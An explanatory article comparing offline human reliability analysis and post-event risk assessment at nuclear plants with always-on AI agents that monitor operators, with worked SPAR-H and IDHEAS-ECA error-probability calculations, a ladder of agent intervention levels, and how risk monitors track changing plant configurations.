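# Always-on AI monitoring and post-event analysis in safety-critical plants: how they differ, and what to check before an agent intervenes

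## What do the two approaches do, and when does each act?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the study of how people may fail at a task and how likely that is. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the field to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. The nuclear industry adopted it in the 1970s. Other hazardous industries also use it, some with their own methods (Bell and Holroyd, *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, 2009). HRA analysts work away from the running plant. Researchers are now building always-on agents, which are AI systems that run continuously, keep a memory and read the plant's data. These agents can intervene unprompted while an event unfolds.

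In a made-up example, a nuclear plant has two cooling pumps, A and B, and pump A is out for maintenance. At four in the morning, pump B stops and a low-flow alarm sounds. The operator is tired and opens the screen for pump A. The operator takes two minutes to find the right screen and restart pump B. The flow recovers and nothing breaks.

### The terms

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status signals that a plant sends to its control and recording systems. Here it includes the falling flow, the alarm and the moment pump B stopped. The plant configuration is which equipment is running, on standby or out of service at a given moment, and how the systems are lined up. On this night, pump B had no spare. The operator state, which no flow meter measures, is the current workload, fatigue, attention and understanding of the people at the controls.

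In HRA, the human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task in a defined context, such as the chance that a night crew with pump A out fails to restart pump B before the coolant gets too hot. A performance influencing factor is a condition that raises or lowers that chance. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, an HRA method from 2022, lists twenty, including mental fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the design of screens and controls. Fatigue as a performance influencing factor is an analyst's judgement about a type of situation, such as the end of a night shift, whereas fatigue as part of the operator state is how tired this particular operator is at 4:02.

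A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that estimates how often an accident would occur from combinations of equipment failures and human errors. The NRC's glossary of risk terms defines a minimal cutset as the smallest combination of failures that leads to core damage (or to failure of the containment building), which can include both unavailable equipment and human errors. For example, if the plant had no other way to cool the core, one minimal cutset would be that pump A is out of service, pump B stops, and the crew fails to restart pump B. An ordinary PRA includes the chance that pump A is out on any given day, while a risk monitor recalculates the estimate when pump A is actually out.

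### What an analyst does a month later

A month after the event, a risk analyst reviews the telemetry, the alarm log, the maintenance records and the crew's account, already knowing how the event ended.

An IDHEAS-ECA analysis starts with a narrative and a timeline. The NRC wants the narrative to cover the initial conditions, including equipment out of service, temporary system alignments and anyone doing two jobs at once, so pump A's outage goes in at the start. The analyst then defines the human failure, identifies the tasks on which success depended, and considers which mental function failed: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, or coordination between teams. The operator in the example heard the alarm, so detection worked. The operator may have forgotten that pump A was out, which is a failure of understanding, or may have known and clicked the wrong tab.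 These failures call for different remedies. The click log looks the same in both cases, but an interview might show which one occurred.

Post-event analysts also look for causes that predate the alarm. Kelly and Boring distinguish active errors, which set off an event, from latent errors, which go unnoticed in the plant long before it. If a designer gave the two pumps nearly identical screens, that was a latent error, and an analyst with a month to investigate can examine the design. Kelly and Boring also teach safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that investigators should start with the human error and look for what led to it.

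The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) covers how to assess how close a plant came to an accident, drawing on analyses of more than 900 accident precursors since 1969. The agency's probabilistic risk assessment models come with industry-average human error probabilities. An analyst may recalculate one to fit the event or add a human failure that the model lacks. An analyst who adds a failure should consult an expert in human reliability analysis and write down the technical basis. If pump A was out because it had broken, the analyst also estimates how long the fault existed, normally including the repair time, because a longer exposure adds more risk.

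A month is typical, but assessments under the handbook that feed the NRC's incident investigation programme can take place during repairs. Even these come too late to help the operator find the right screen.

### What an agent tries to do within the minute

The agent has only the data up to 4:02. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for digital nuclear control rooms, developed on a simulator, that shows the intended sequence fairly clearly.

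A neural network reads the telemetry and classifies the event while a logging tool records the operator's cursor movements and clicks. Another component maps the emergency procedure onto the control-room screens to find the sequence of clicks it requires. The agent then runs a simulated operator through that sequence to estimate how long the job will take and where confusion is likely, while a large language model assesses the performance influencing factors and produces a human error probability (HEP). These results go to a safety gate, a check outside the AI model that allows each action the agent proposes, blocks it, or sends it for human approval. The gate may let the agent help the operator find the right screen when risk is low, but when risk is high the agent can only suggest an action and explain it, and the operator must approve before anything happens.

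On the night shift, the agent would succeed if it detected that pump B had stopped while the operator was clicking through pump A's screens, and offered a shortcut to the right one. Doing this "within the minute" is an aim that the agent might miss. Xiao and colleagues report a processing time of under 150 seconds for the language-model step alone, so a slow run would finish after the operator had restarted the pump. The agent would also only be estimating the operator's tiredness, because it infers mental state from a simulation. Xiao and colleagues leave eye-tracking and brain recordings to future work.

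### Before, during and after

Xiao and colleagues describe current HRA models as mostly offline, retrospective or dependent on separate simulator sessions. HRA is offline, but only about half of the field is retrospective, so looking backwards does not fully distinguish HRA from the agent, which monitors current conditions.

Kelly and Boring divide HRA into a retrospective type, such as a regulator's review of an event, and a prospective type, in which analysts look for possible errors in a system not yet in service or an incident nobody has yet encountered. Plant owners submit the prospective type when they seek regulatory approval. IDHEAS-ECA serves both purposes. The NRC intends it for building baseline PRAs and reviewing requests to amend a licence, and also for judging events and inspection findings. A prospective analysis can cover only the situations the analyst thinks of. If someone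 had done one for the two-pump system and considered a crew restarting pump B with pump A out, they might have got the look-alike screens changed before the plant started operating.

HRA is used before operation and after an event. The always-on agent works during operation, a period that plants have otherwise left to operators, alarms and automatic protection, along with some AI. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives online condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and anomaly detection as the classic examples, and research on AI for nuclear plants goes back several decades. Those applications monitor equipment. A design like NuHF-Claw is new in that it also monitors the operator, though it calculates the HEP using IDHEAS-ECA, a method borrowed from HRA. The two approaches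 therefore differ mostly in when they act and how their results are used.

### The ladder of interventions

An intervention is anything the agent does that can change what operators or equipment do, from an alert to a control command. The ladder below starts with recording, the step before intervention.

1. Record only. The agent logs "pump B stopped, operator on pump A screen" where nobody on shift will see it. A mistake costs nothing that night, although it may mislead whoever reads the log later.
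2. Display. The agent puts its diagnosis on a panel that operators can consult or ignore. A wrong diagnosis can mislead the people who look.
3. Alert. The agent interrupts. A false alert draws attention away from the real alarm, possibly at the worst time.
4. Recommend an action. The agent advises the operator to restart pump B. If the advice is wrong and the operator takes it, the plant suffers, but a person had the chance to catch the mistake.
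5. Require confirmation of an operator's action. The operator sends a command to pump A, and the agent holds it until the operator confirms. A needless hold delays a correct action. With an hour in hand that is a nuisance, and with thirty seconds it could decide the outcome.
6. Change a setting within limits. The agent raises a flow setting inside a band that engineers fixed beforehand. A mistake now reaches the plant before anyone has looked at it. The band caps the damage so long as it suits the plant configuration, and a band drawn up for two pumps may be wrong for one.
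7. Act on safety equipment. The agent starts, stops or blocks equipment that exists to prevent an accident. A mistake can take away the protection that was meant to contain mistakes made lower down.

Mistakes become more serious as an AI system gains autonomy, largely because people have less chance to check its output. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses this reasoning and sorts AI systems by how autonomous they are and how much their failure would matter. When AI helps to design or maintain a safety system, people can verify the output before acting on it. When AI tunes a control or protection algorithm, they may not be able to verify it in a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to contain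 the failure. The regulators also say that low autonomy does not guarantee low risk. The level of autonomy determines how a mistake reaches the plant, but the size of the harm depends on what the mistake affects. In one of their examples, an AI system with no access to controls analyses turbine maintenance data to see which jobs the plant could cut back. The reduced maintenance could cause more spurious turbine trips, which could lead to more reactor trips and more demands on the reactor's safety systems.

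The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 gives an official scale to compare with the ladder. Level 0 is no AI. At level 1, AI gives guidance that would not affect plant safety. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3, AI makes decisions under human supervision, and at level 4 it makes them alone. Displays, alerts and recommendations belong at level 1 or 2, depending on whether they could affect plant safety. Changing settings and acting on safety equipment belong at level 3 or 4. Requiring confirmation has no obvious place on the scale, because the human makes the decision and the AI checks it.

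Machines already act on safety equipment. A reactor protection system, for example, operates automatically when a measurement crosses a defined limit. The NRC calls this automation because engineers wrote the rule in advance. It reserves the word "autonomy" for systems whose trigger and response both come from training on data. The top rung of the ladder refers to autonomous systems in this sense.

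### The approaches side by side

| | HRA before operation | Always-on agent during operation | Post-event analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Weeks or months | Seconds to minutes | Days to months |
| Data available | Design documents, procedures, error data from simulators and other plants | Telemetry and operator actions so far; outcome unknown | Full records, interviews, equipment tests; outcome known |
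| Who reviews the result | Other analysts, and the regulator if approval depends on it | The operator on shift, where there is time; otherwise only the safety gate | Other analysts, HRA experts, the regulator |
| What a wrong answer costs | A weak design or procedure stays in use until someone revisits it | Distraction, delay or a wrong action in the middle of the event | The plant fixes the wrong cause and the real one remains |

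HRA gives a rough probability that a crew will fail, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for the agent, so the table doesn't compare how often each approach is wrong. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the Canadian, British and American regulators acknowledged in their paper that nobody yet has a way to work out how likely an AI component is to fail.

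## How does offline human reliability analysis put a number on an error?

A human reliability analyst starts with a base probability of error for the type of task, adjusts it for the circumstances, and enters the result into a model of the whole plant. The arithmetic is simple, and analysts disagree mostly about which circumstances matter and how much.

NRC analysts can use either of two methods, SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA, when they assess an event. SPAR-H dates from 2005 and shares its name with the agency's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which are PRAs of individual American plants. IDHEAS-ECA is newer and more detailed, and the agency has been exploring a move to it. The December 2025 revision of the NRC's event-assessment handbook covers both methods.

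### Defining the failure

In a PRA, a human failure event is the loss of a component, system or function caused by human inaction or a wrong action. For the night shift with pump A out, the event could be defined as "the crew fails to restart pump B before the coolant gets too hot". "The operator opened the wrong screen" would not qualify, because opening a screen doesn't disable anything. The operator eventually restarted pump B, but the analyst still needs the probability of failure because the assessment measures how close the plant came to an accident.

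SPAR-H divides the failure into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from working out what has gone wrong to deciding to act, and has a base HEP of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision and has a base HEP of 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) traces the action figure to error rates for simple movements such as pressing a button or turning a dial. It recommends including both parts unless there is a good reason to drop one, because operators rarely act without some thought.

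### Judging the circumstances

SPAR-H has eight performance shaping factors, its name for performance influencing factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes displays and controls), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has several levels, each with a multiplier. The nominal level has a multiplier of 1, which leaves the error probability unchanged. Analysts should move a factor off nominal only if they have enough information to judge it and believe it significantly affected the chance of failure.

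Assessing even a single factor, such as available time, can take a lot of judgement. The analyst compares the time available with the time the crew needs. Whaley and colleagues have the analyst set aside a reasonable time for the action and leave the rest for diagnosis. If the coolant in the example would overheat in ten minutes and restarting the pump comfortably takes one, the crew has nine minutes to work out what is wrong. The analyst then has to estimate how long an average operator would need to do that, including gathering information and talking to colleagues.

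Now suppose the night had gone worse, with several other systems malfunctioning when pump B stopped. An analyst rates the diagnosis as follows, using the multipliers in the SPAR-H worksheets:

| Factor | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Highly complex | 5 |
| Ergonomics | Poor (near-identical screens) | 10 |
| The other five | Nominal | 1 |

The multipliers combine to 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, which would mean that the crew was certain to fail. That can't be right, since crews do succeed under high stress with bad displays. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

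HEP = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50

The correction applies the multiplier to the odds of failure instead of the probability, so no multiplier can push the probability past 1. A base HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99, which is a probability of just over 0.5.

The 2005 worksheets call for this correction whenever three or more factors are negative, and the handbook calls for it when the HEP approaches or exceeds 1.0. Both rules apply to the example, but the correction oddly cancels the effect of high stress. With nominal stress, the other two factors would multiply to 50, giving an uncorrected HEP of 0.50. Adding high stress triggers the correction, which leaves the HEP at 0.50.

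The action part has a lower error probability of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, given high stress and poor displays but no special complexity. The crew fails if either part fails, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts the overlap, which gives 0.50 + 0.02 − (0.50 × 0.02) = 0.51.

That figure depends on which factors the analyst counts. Whaley and colleagues repeatedly warn against double counting, which means penalising one problem under two factors. If the look-alike screens were the only source of complexity, the analyst should count them under ergonomics and leave complexity at nominal, which lowers the diagnosis HEP to 0.20. But the guidance also says that people think less well in the early hours, even if they are used to night shifts, and that "degraded fitness" may be appropriate. Adding that level, which has a multiplier of 5, to the original three factors raises the diagnosis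 HEP to 0.83. Two careful analysts with the same records could therefore differ by a factor of four without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### When one error makes another likely

Core damage usually takes several failures, and some of them may be human. Suppose the made-up plant also has a backup cooling system that the crew must start by hand. If the crew left pump B alone because they believed pump A was running, the same belief would also keep them from starting the backup.

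If two errors each have a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01 and are independent, the chance of both is 0.0001. SPAR-H adapts five levels of dependence (zero, low, moderate, high and complete) from the older Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). At high dependence, THERP's formula puts the probability of the second error, once the first has occurred, at (1 + 0.01) / 2, or about 0.5. The chance of both errors is then about 0.005, roughly fifty times higher than if they were independent.

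The choice of level can therefore matter more than anything in the factor ratings. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence to mindset, meaning that the operators have a wrong picture of the plant that persists from one task to the next. The guidance treats dependence between whole failure events as the exception, so two human errors in the same cutset are not automatically dependent. An analyst who claims dependence should be able to name a reason, such as misleading feedback or a situation that resembles one the crew often sees. The analyst should also look for anything that could have corrected the crew's picture, such as a new alarm or a different person arriving. Time can help too, though the handbook warns that ten minutes may make no difference where a shift change would. If the crew did something right between the two errors, they may have understood the situation by then, but a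 cutset lists only failures, so the analyst has to check the full sequence for successes.

Multiplying small numbers can also produce absurdly low probabilities, so the handbook recommends a minimum HEP of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, for a single human failure. The same minimum applies to a combination of failures, unless the analyst has good grounds for treating them as largely independent. Whaley and colleagues explain the reasoning with heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An analyst who puts an operator's chance of error at one in a million has left out the chance that the operator collapses at the controls. Operators can also persist in a mistake when they have plenty of time to correct it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

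### From an error to an accident

In the baseline PRA, every item in a cutset has a probability, usually a small one. An event assessment replaces some of those probabilities with what happened. If the loss of pump B had shut down the reactor, the analyst would set the probability of that initiating event to 1.0 and of every other initiating event to zero. The analyst would enter failed equipment as "true". The NRC prefers this to 1.0 because the software then also accounts for the possibility that the same cause could have disabled similar equipment. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would have ended in core damage.

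This makes the HEP far more influential than in the baseline model. If restarting pump B had been the only way left to cool the core, the conditional core damage probability would equal the HEP, 0.51. If core damage had also required an automatic backup to fail, with a probability of one in a thousand, the result would be 0.00051. In either case, the analyst who chose 0.20 for the diagnosis would report less than half that risk.

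NRC programmes use the result differently. The Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which looks for events that could have led to core damage, uses the conditional probability unchanged. The Significance Determination Process assesses the importance of a plant owner's shortcomings, so its analysts subtract the risk that the same type of initiating event normally poses in 24 hours. When equipment was degraded but the reactor did not trip, analysts calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. When an event involves both a trip and an existing fault, analysts calculate the two results separately and record the higher one, because adding them would count some of the risk twice.

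### Separating thinking from time

SPAR-H treats time as one factor among eight. IDHEAS-ECA gives it a separate calculation. The cognitive part, Pc, is the probability that the crew fails in one of the method's five mental functions, even with enough time. The time part, Pt, is the probability that the crew needs longer than the plant allows. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both kinds of failure, which gives:

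P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

In *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, Hunter, Pan and colleagues worked through an emergency action called feed and bleed. A pressurised-water reactor normally removes heat through steam generators, which need feedwater. If all the feedwater is lost, operators can inject water directly into the reactor's cooling system and open relief valves to let the hot coolant out. In the base case, the plant has lost its outside power and then its auxiliary feedwater.

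Hunter and colleagues judged that three of the five mental functions could fail. Detection has a base probability of 0.0001, which they raised to 0.003 because the operators would face two competing sets of alarms, one from the power loss and one from the feedwater failure. Understanding stayed at its base of 0.001 and action at 0.0001, since crews train for this emergency and the steps are simple. They left out coordination because a single crew does everything from the control room, and decision-making because the procedure tells the crew what to do. Pc is the chance that at least one of the three functions fails:

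Pc = 1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.004

The time part needed more guesswork. Four plants' estimates of how long the job takes ranged from two to eight minutes, although their procedures should be nearly identical. NRC training staff thought it took less than five. Hunter and colleagues chose a median of five minutes and assumed that the crew had at least twenty. They also had to estimate how widely crews vary. Pt is 0.02 if one crew in twenty needs more than fifteen minutes, but 0.0005 if one in twenty needs more than ten. They chose the narrower spread as their best estimate, based on engineering judgement and a preliminary look at simulator data.

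The analysis also covered a harder case, in which the crew might get another source of water working. Operators could delay feed and bleed in the hope that the other source will come on in time, so the calculation also includes possible failures of decision-making, as well as conflicting goals and emotional stress.

| Feed-and-bleed case | Pc | Pt | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, crews vary little | 0.004 | 0.0005 | about 0.0045 |
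| Base case, crews vary widely | 0.004 | 0.02 | about 0.024 |
| Another water source might be restored | 0.04 | 0.004 | about 0.04 |

The harder case has about ten times the HEP of the base case because the crew has reasons to hesitate. The NRC's standard models had used a single HEP of 0.02 for feed and bleed at every pressurised-water reactor and in nearly every scenario. If the new analysis is right, that figure is about four times too high for the base case and half of what it should be for the harder case. But changing only the assumed variation between crews can change the base case's HEP by a factor of five, and the NRC had not finished its guidance on how to choose that variation.

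IDHEAS-ECA has a better documented foundation than a set of multipliers agreed by experts. The NRC collected human-error data from many sources in a companion report, IDHEAS-DATA, and generalised most of it to develop the method. An analyst still has to match that general data to a particular event. Even counting alarms takes judgement. Hunter and colleagues treated all the alarms from one underlying cause as a single signal, and wanted clearer counting rules so that analysts would differ less.

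### Checking predictions against real crews

Two large studies tested HRA predictions on licensed operators in simulators. The NRC and its partners ran one of them, the International HRA Empirical Study, at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen crews dealt with simulated emergencies, and thirteen HRA teams used a variety of methods to predict how the crews would do. The emergencies were a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, each in an easy and a complex version. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) compared the predictions with nine human failure events from the tube ruptures. The feedwater scenarios provided six more events.

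The crews did not know in advance what would happen, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw any results. The HRA teams also had to explain why crews would struggle, so a team could not score well just by getting a number right by chance.

Fourteen crews is a lot for a simulator study but very few for measuring small probabilities. Even if all fourteen succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). The study could therefore show that a team had given a low HEP to a task that crews often failed, but it could hardly distinguish an HEP of 0.01 from one of 0.001, so the assessors gave most weight to the reasons behind each prediction. Their most important numerical check was whether a method had been too optimistic about the hardest tasks.

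*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later conference paper, reports that the methods' calculations and the experimental results spanned close to three orders of magnitude. It also reports an underestimate relative to the experiment in one accident scenario and an overestimate in another, so no single correction factor would fix both. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to unclear guidance, which made the depth of an analysis depend on the analyst's knowledge and experience.

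Because almost every team at Halden used a different method, the study could not tell whether a poor analysis was due to the method or to how the team applied it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) was designed to separate the two. Nine HRA teams applied four methods, with at least two teams on each, and predicted how four crews from an American plant would handle three scenarios on the plant's own training simulator. Unlike the Halden teams, the analysts could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

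The predictions improved. Forester and colleagues found less variation than in the international study, and in most cases the predicted HEPs fell as the tasks got easier. The teams still disagreed significantly about every failure event. SPAR-H gave less consistent numbers than ASEP, an older and simpler method. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because several analysts had taken part in both studies and most knew the earlier results. With only four crews, the experiment had even less power to check the absolute numbers than the one at Halden.

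Teams that used the same method sometimes arrived at similar HEPs for quite different reasons, with one attributing the error to the diagnosis and another to the action. This might do no harm in a PRA, which uses only the number, but it would matter to a plant manager deciding whether to redesign a screen or retrain the crew.

Forester and colleagues traced the differences to both the methods and the people using them. Teams broke tasks down differently, estimated different completion times, and had different standards for assuming that a crew would catch its own mistake. When a method lacked a factor that analysts thought important, they used another factor more broadly to account for it. Some analysts thoroughly studied the scenario but then had no good way to turn their analysis into a number with the method.

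Together, the studies support using human error probabilities (HEPs) to rank tasks and find the ones that need attention. They give much less support to treating an HEP of 0.02 as different from one of 0.04.

### What the extra time is worth

An offline analyst has the full record, the interviews and time to change a rating when a colleague objects, advantages that no live system can match. But more information does not always bring analysts closer to agreement. The American teams thought their plant visit was a great benefit, but they approached the interviews differently and came away with different impressions of what the trainers had told them.

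Hindsight is another problem, which the simulator studies did not test for. Their HRA teams made predictions without knowing how the crews had performed, whereas an analyst assessing a real event knows how it ended. If an operator opened the wrong screen and then recovered, the analyst may see the operator as careless or alert, depending on whether they focus on the error or the recovery. The scoring rules offer some protection, because a factor stays at nominal unless the analyst can show that it affected performance.

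That protection has a drawback. SPAR-H's "insufficient information" level has the same multiplier as nominal, so if nobody recorded how tired the operator was, the calculation treats the operator as rested. Whaley and colleagues note that event reports rarely document personal matters such as illness, medication or family trouble. Even with the extra month, the analysis will miss these unless an interviewer asks about them.

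HEPs also describe a fixed context. The NRC's standard models often use one HEP for the same action in several accident sequences, and Hunter and colleagues warn that this can make risk estimates too high or too low. Analysts can break the action into separate cases, as Hunter's team did for feed and bleed, but the work is slow. That one example took considerable effort, partly because NRC staff have limited access to each plant's own data and calculations. A plant can change its configuration many times before such a detailed analysis is finished.

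### Simulated operators and language models

With simulation, offline analysis can account for conditions that change during an event. HUNTER, the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability, is a framework for dynamic HRA that does this by having a virtual operator work through a scenario. Park, Boring and Ulrich describe the module that evaluates the virtual operator's performance shaping factors. In the pump example, an analyst could simulate the same night many times, with pump A available in some runs and out in others, or with a second alarm arriving at different moments. Stress could start low and rise as the coolant warmed, instead of having one rating for the whole event.

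This would give the analyst many more cases than anyone could work through by hand, but it would not show whether the ratings are right. The module uses the same eight factors as SPAR-H, and if high stress should triple the chance of an error instead of doubling it, every simulated night will contain that mistake.

Most of the effort in the feed-and-bleed example went into finding evidence and matching it to the method's categories, and language models can take over some of that work. KRAIL, for example, combines IDHEAS with large language models to produce base HEPs semi-automatically, retrieving relevant information from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). An analyst can use it offline, with time to check each step, although later designs also use it during operation.

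A language model would have to make the same choices that divided the human teams, such as whether look-alike screens count as poor ergonomics, high complexity or both, and whether a crew would have noticed its own mistake. Running the same model with the same settings at every plant might make the answers more uniform, but that wouldn't necessarily make the reasoning sound, since teams in the American study sometimes agreed on a number for incompatible reasons. A reviewer would need to see the model's reasons as well as its HEP, and check those reasons against the event record.

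The Halden protocol would be a fair test. A language model could receive the same information as the human teams and submit its predictions before anyone compared them with the crews' results. The test would need new scenarios, because the original results have been public for years and a model may have learned them in training.

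## How does a monitor follow a plant whose configuration keeps changing?

Risk monitors recalculate the PRA result when the plant configuration changes. They first went into service in 1988 at Heysham and Torness, two British nuclear stations, according to *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which uses PSA (probabilistic safety assessment) as another name for PRA. The OECD counted more than 110 risk monitors in operation by the end of 2003. Of the tools plants already use, they are probably the closest to an always-on agent, although they track equipment and largely leave out the crew.

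*Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), lists planned maintenance, routine tests, breakdowns, weather and changes of operating mode as reasons a plant's configuration changes. American plants also take safety equipment out of service while the reactor is running, within regulatory time limits, partly to shorten refuelling outages. Since 1999, NRC rules have required them to assess and manage the added risk before starting this work.

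### From a pump outage to a coloured warning

Suppose the crew of the made-up plant takes pump A out for maintenance. *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) describes how a real plant with two reactors would handle this. A planner or operator adds the pump to a list of active items in the software. A mapping database links each item to one or more basic events, which are the individual failures at the bottom of the PRA's fault trees. A fault tree is a logic diagram of the ways a system can fail.

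The risk monitor sets the PRA's average maintenance-outage probabilities to zero and relies on the user to enter which equipment is actually out of service. When the user lists pump A as out, the software sets its event to TRUE and solves the model again. A cutset that previously required both pumps to fail now requires only pump B to fail, which makes it far more likely. Changes in line-up also switch events on or off. Severe weather, or work that might trip the reactor, instead raises the frequency of an initiating event.

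The reason for the outage can matter as much as the outage itself. Knudsen and Smith (2013), in *Technical Basis Guide Describing How to Perform Safety Margin Configuration Risk Management*, distinguish a pump that is out for planned work from one that has broken. A flow meter reads zero in both cases, so a monitor can't distinguish them from that reading alone. Planned work on pump A gives no reason to think pump B is more likely to fail than usual. If pump A broke from a cause that pump B might share, the analyst should raise pump B's failure probability, as in an event assessment.

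Solving the model also takes time. The monitor at China's Tianwan plant solves the full fault-tree logic for each new configuration because the plant wanted accurate results, according to *Application of Web-based Risk Monitor in Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2014). If the configuration changes again before the calculation finishes, the software marks the result as out of date.

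The result then falls into a colour band. Weglian gives typical thresholds for two scales. The instantaneous scale is the current core damage frequency divided by the baseline. The cumulative scale is the total extra probability of core damage over the time the plant spends in each configuration.

| Colour | Instantaneous (times baseline) | Cumulative (added probability) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
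| Green | Up to 2 | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Normal work controls |
| Yellow | Above 2 | Above 10⁻⁶ | Some risk management actions |
| Orange | Above 10 | Above 5 × 10⁻⁶ | More risk management actions |
| Red | Above 20 | Above 10⁻⁵ | Never entered voluntarily; reduce the risk or shut down |

Risk management actions include briefing operators on the tasks that matter most, working around the clock to finish a repair, and postponing other jobs. At the plant Moreno and colleagues describe, a senior operator announces a yellow condition over the loudspeakers before the work begins. Staff may also put signs and barriers around equipment that is still available, so nobody disables it by accident.

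Planners use the monitor well before the work starts. At the same plant, one draft schedule took an auxiliary feedwater pump and a component cooling water pump out of service at the same time, which turned the plant's status yellow. Doing the two jobs one after the other kept it green. When something breaks unexpectedly, the senior operator checks the new configuration on the monitor in the control room.

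### Why the two scales disagree

Say the made-up plant has a baseline core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and taking pump A out raises it to 6 × 10⁻⁵. The instantaneous result is:

(6 × 10⁻⁵) / (1 × 10⁻⁵) = 6

The plant therefore turns yellow as soon as the pump goes out. If the work lasts seven days, the cumulative result is:

(6 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × 7/365 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁷

That is just under 10⁻⁶, so the plant stays green for the whole week. It would turn yellow after 7.3 days and orange after about 36.

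The instantaneous scale shows how fast the plant is accumulating risk, and the cumulative scale shows how much it has accumulated, which Weglian compares to a tank filling up. Most American utilities are moving to cumulative thresholds, partly because the ratio can rise even when the plant becomes safer. Suppose the plant installs a better backup system that halves the baseline to 5 × 10⁻⁶, while losing pump A still adds 5 × 10⁻⁵. The plant is now safer with or without the pump. But with pump A out, the ratio rises to 11 and the colour worsens to orange, while the cumulative result doesn't change.

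Instantaneous thresholds are also usually much more conservative, and some regulatory programmes require the cumulative measure. One of them lets a plant keep equipment out of service beyond the normal time limit without asking the NRC each time. The plant must take risk management actions once the added probability reaches 10⁻⁶, and must return the equipment to service before it reaches 10⁻⁵. With pump A out, the added probability would take 73 days to reach 10⁻⁵, but the programme also sets a fixed limit of 30 days.

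The cumulative scale also has a flaw. It can miss brief periods of high risk, which matters more for an agent that has to act within minutes. If some other combination of outages raised the core damage frequency to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for six hours, the ratio would be 25, well into red, but the added probability would be only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is green. As a compromise, Weglian proposes setting the instantaneous threshold at the rate of risk that would add 10⁻⁶ in seven days, which here is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year above the baseline. The pump A outage stays just below this threshold, the six-hour configuration goes far above it, and the plant is no longer penalized for having a safer baseline.

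The colour can also depend on when staff reset the accumulated risk to zero and which baseline they subtract. If they reset it every week, pump A could stay out indefinitely without turning the plant yellow, because each week adds only 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. For the baseline, the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) uses the core damage frequency with all modelled equipment available. A baseline that includes an average year's maintenance is higher, so subtracting it makes the added risk look smaller. If the made-up plant's frequency with everything available were 7 × 10⁻⁶, seven days without pump A would add 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ and turn the plant yellow.

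### What telemetry does not show

At Tianwan, a tool downloads equipment status signals from the plant's information system, converts them with mapping rules, and starts a new calculation when something changes. Zheng and colleagues report almost no delay from this step. But they tell users to review every imported entry, and a decade later Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that risk monitors in general relied mainly on manual input.

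Some of that manual work would be hard to remove, because many facts about the configuration produce no signal. A pump on standby and a pump that a maintenance crew has isolated and tagged out may both show zero flow, but only the first can start. The tagout is recorded in the plant's tagging system, and perhaps on a card hanging from the breaker. A work order can show that a technician will open a valve in ten minutes, before the change appears in telemetry.

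Temporary modifications are even harder to follow. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) tells inspectors to walk through the plant and look for work that has breached a fire or flood barrier, blocked a sprinkler, or introduced temporary equipment that could cause flooding or defeat electrical separation. It also suggests checking for equipment that the risk assessment counts as available but that is unavailable without the staff's knowledge. An agent connected only to the control system could not make these checks.

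A plant's configuration can also include where people are. Moreno and colleagues explain that a plant may count equipment under test as available if an operator can restore it promptly, either from the control room or from a post beside the equipment. The steps must be simple, follow a written procedure, and require no diagnosis or repair. If the operator beside the equipment leaves to help with another job, the equipment no longer counts as available, even though every sensor reading stays the same.

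An agent would therefore need access to the tagging system, the work orders, the shift log and some way to tell where each person is. These sources will sometimes conflict. If the work order lists pump A as back in service but the tagging system still shows a tag on it, the agent should ask the crew before relying on the pump.

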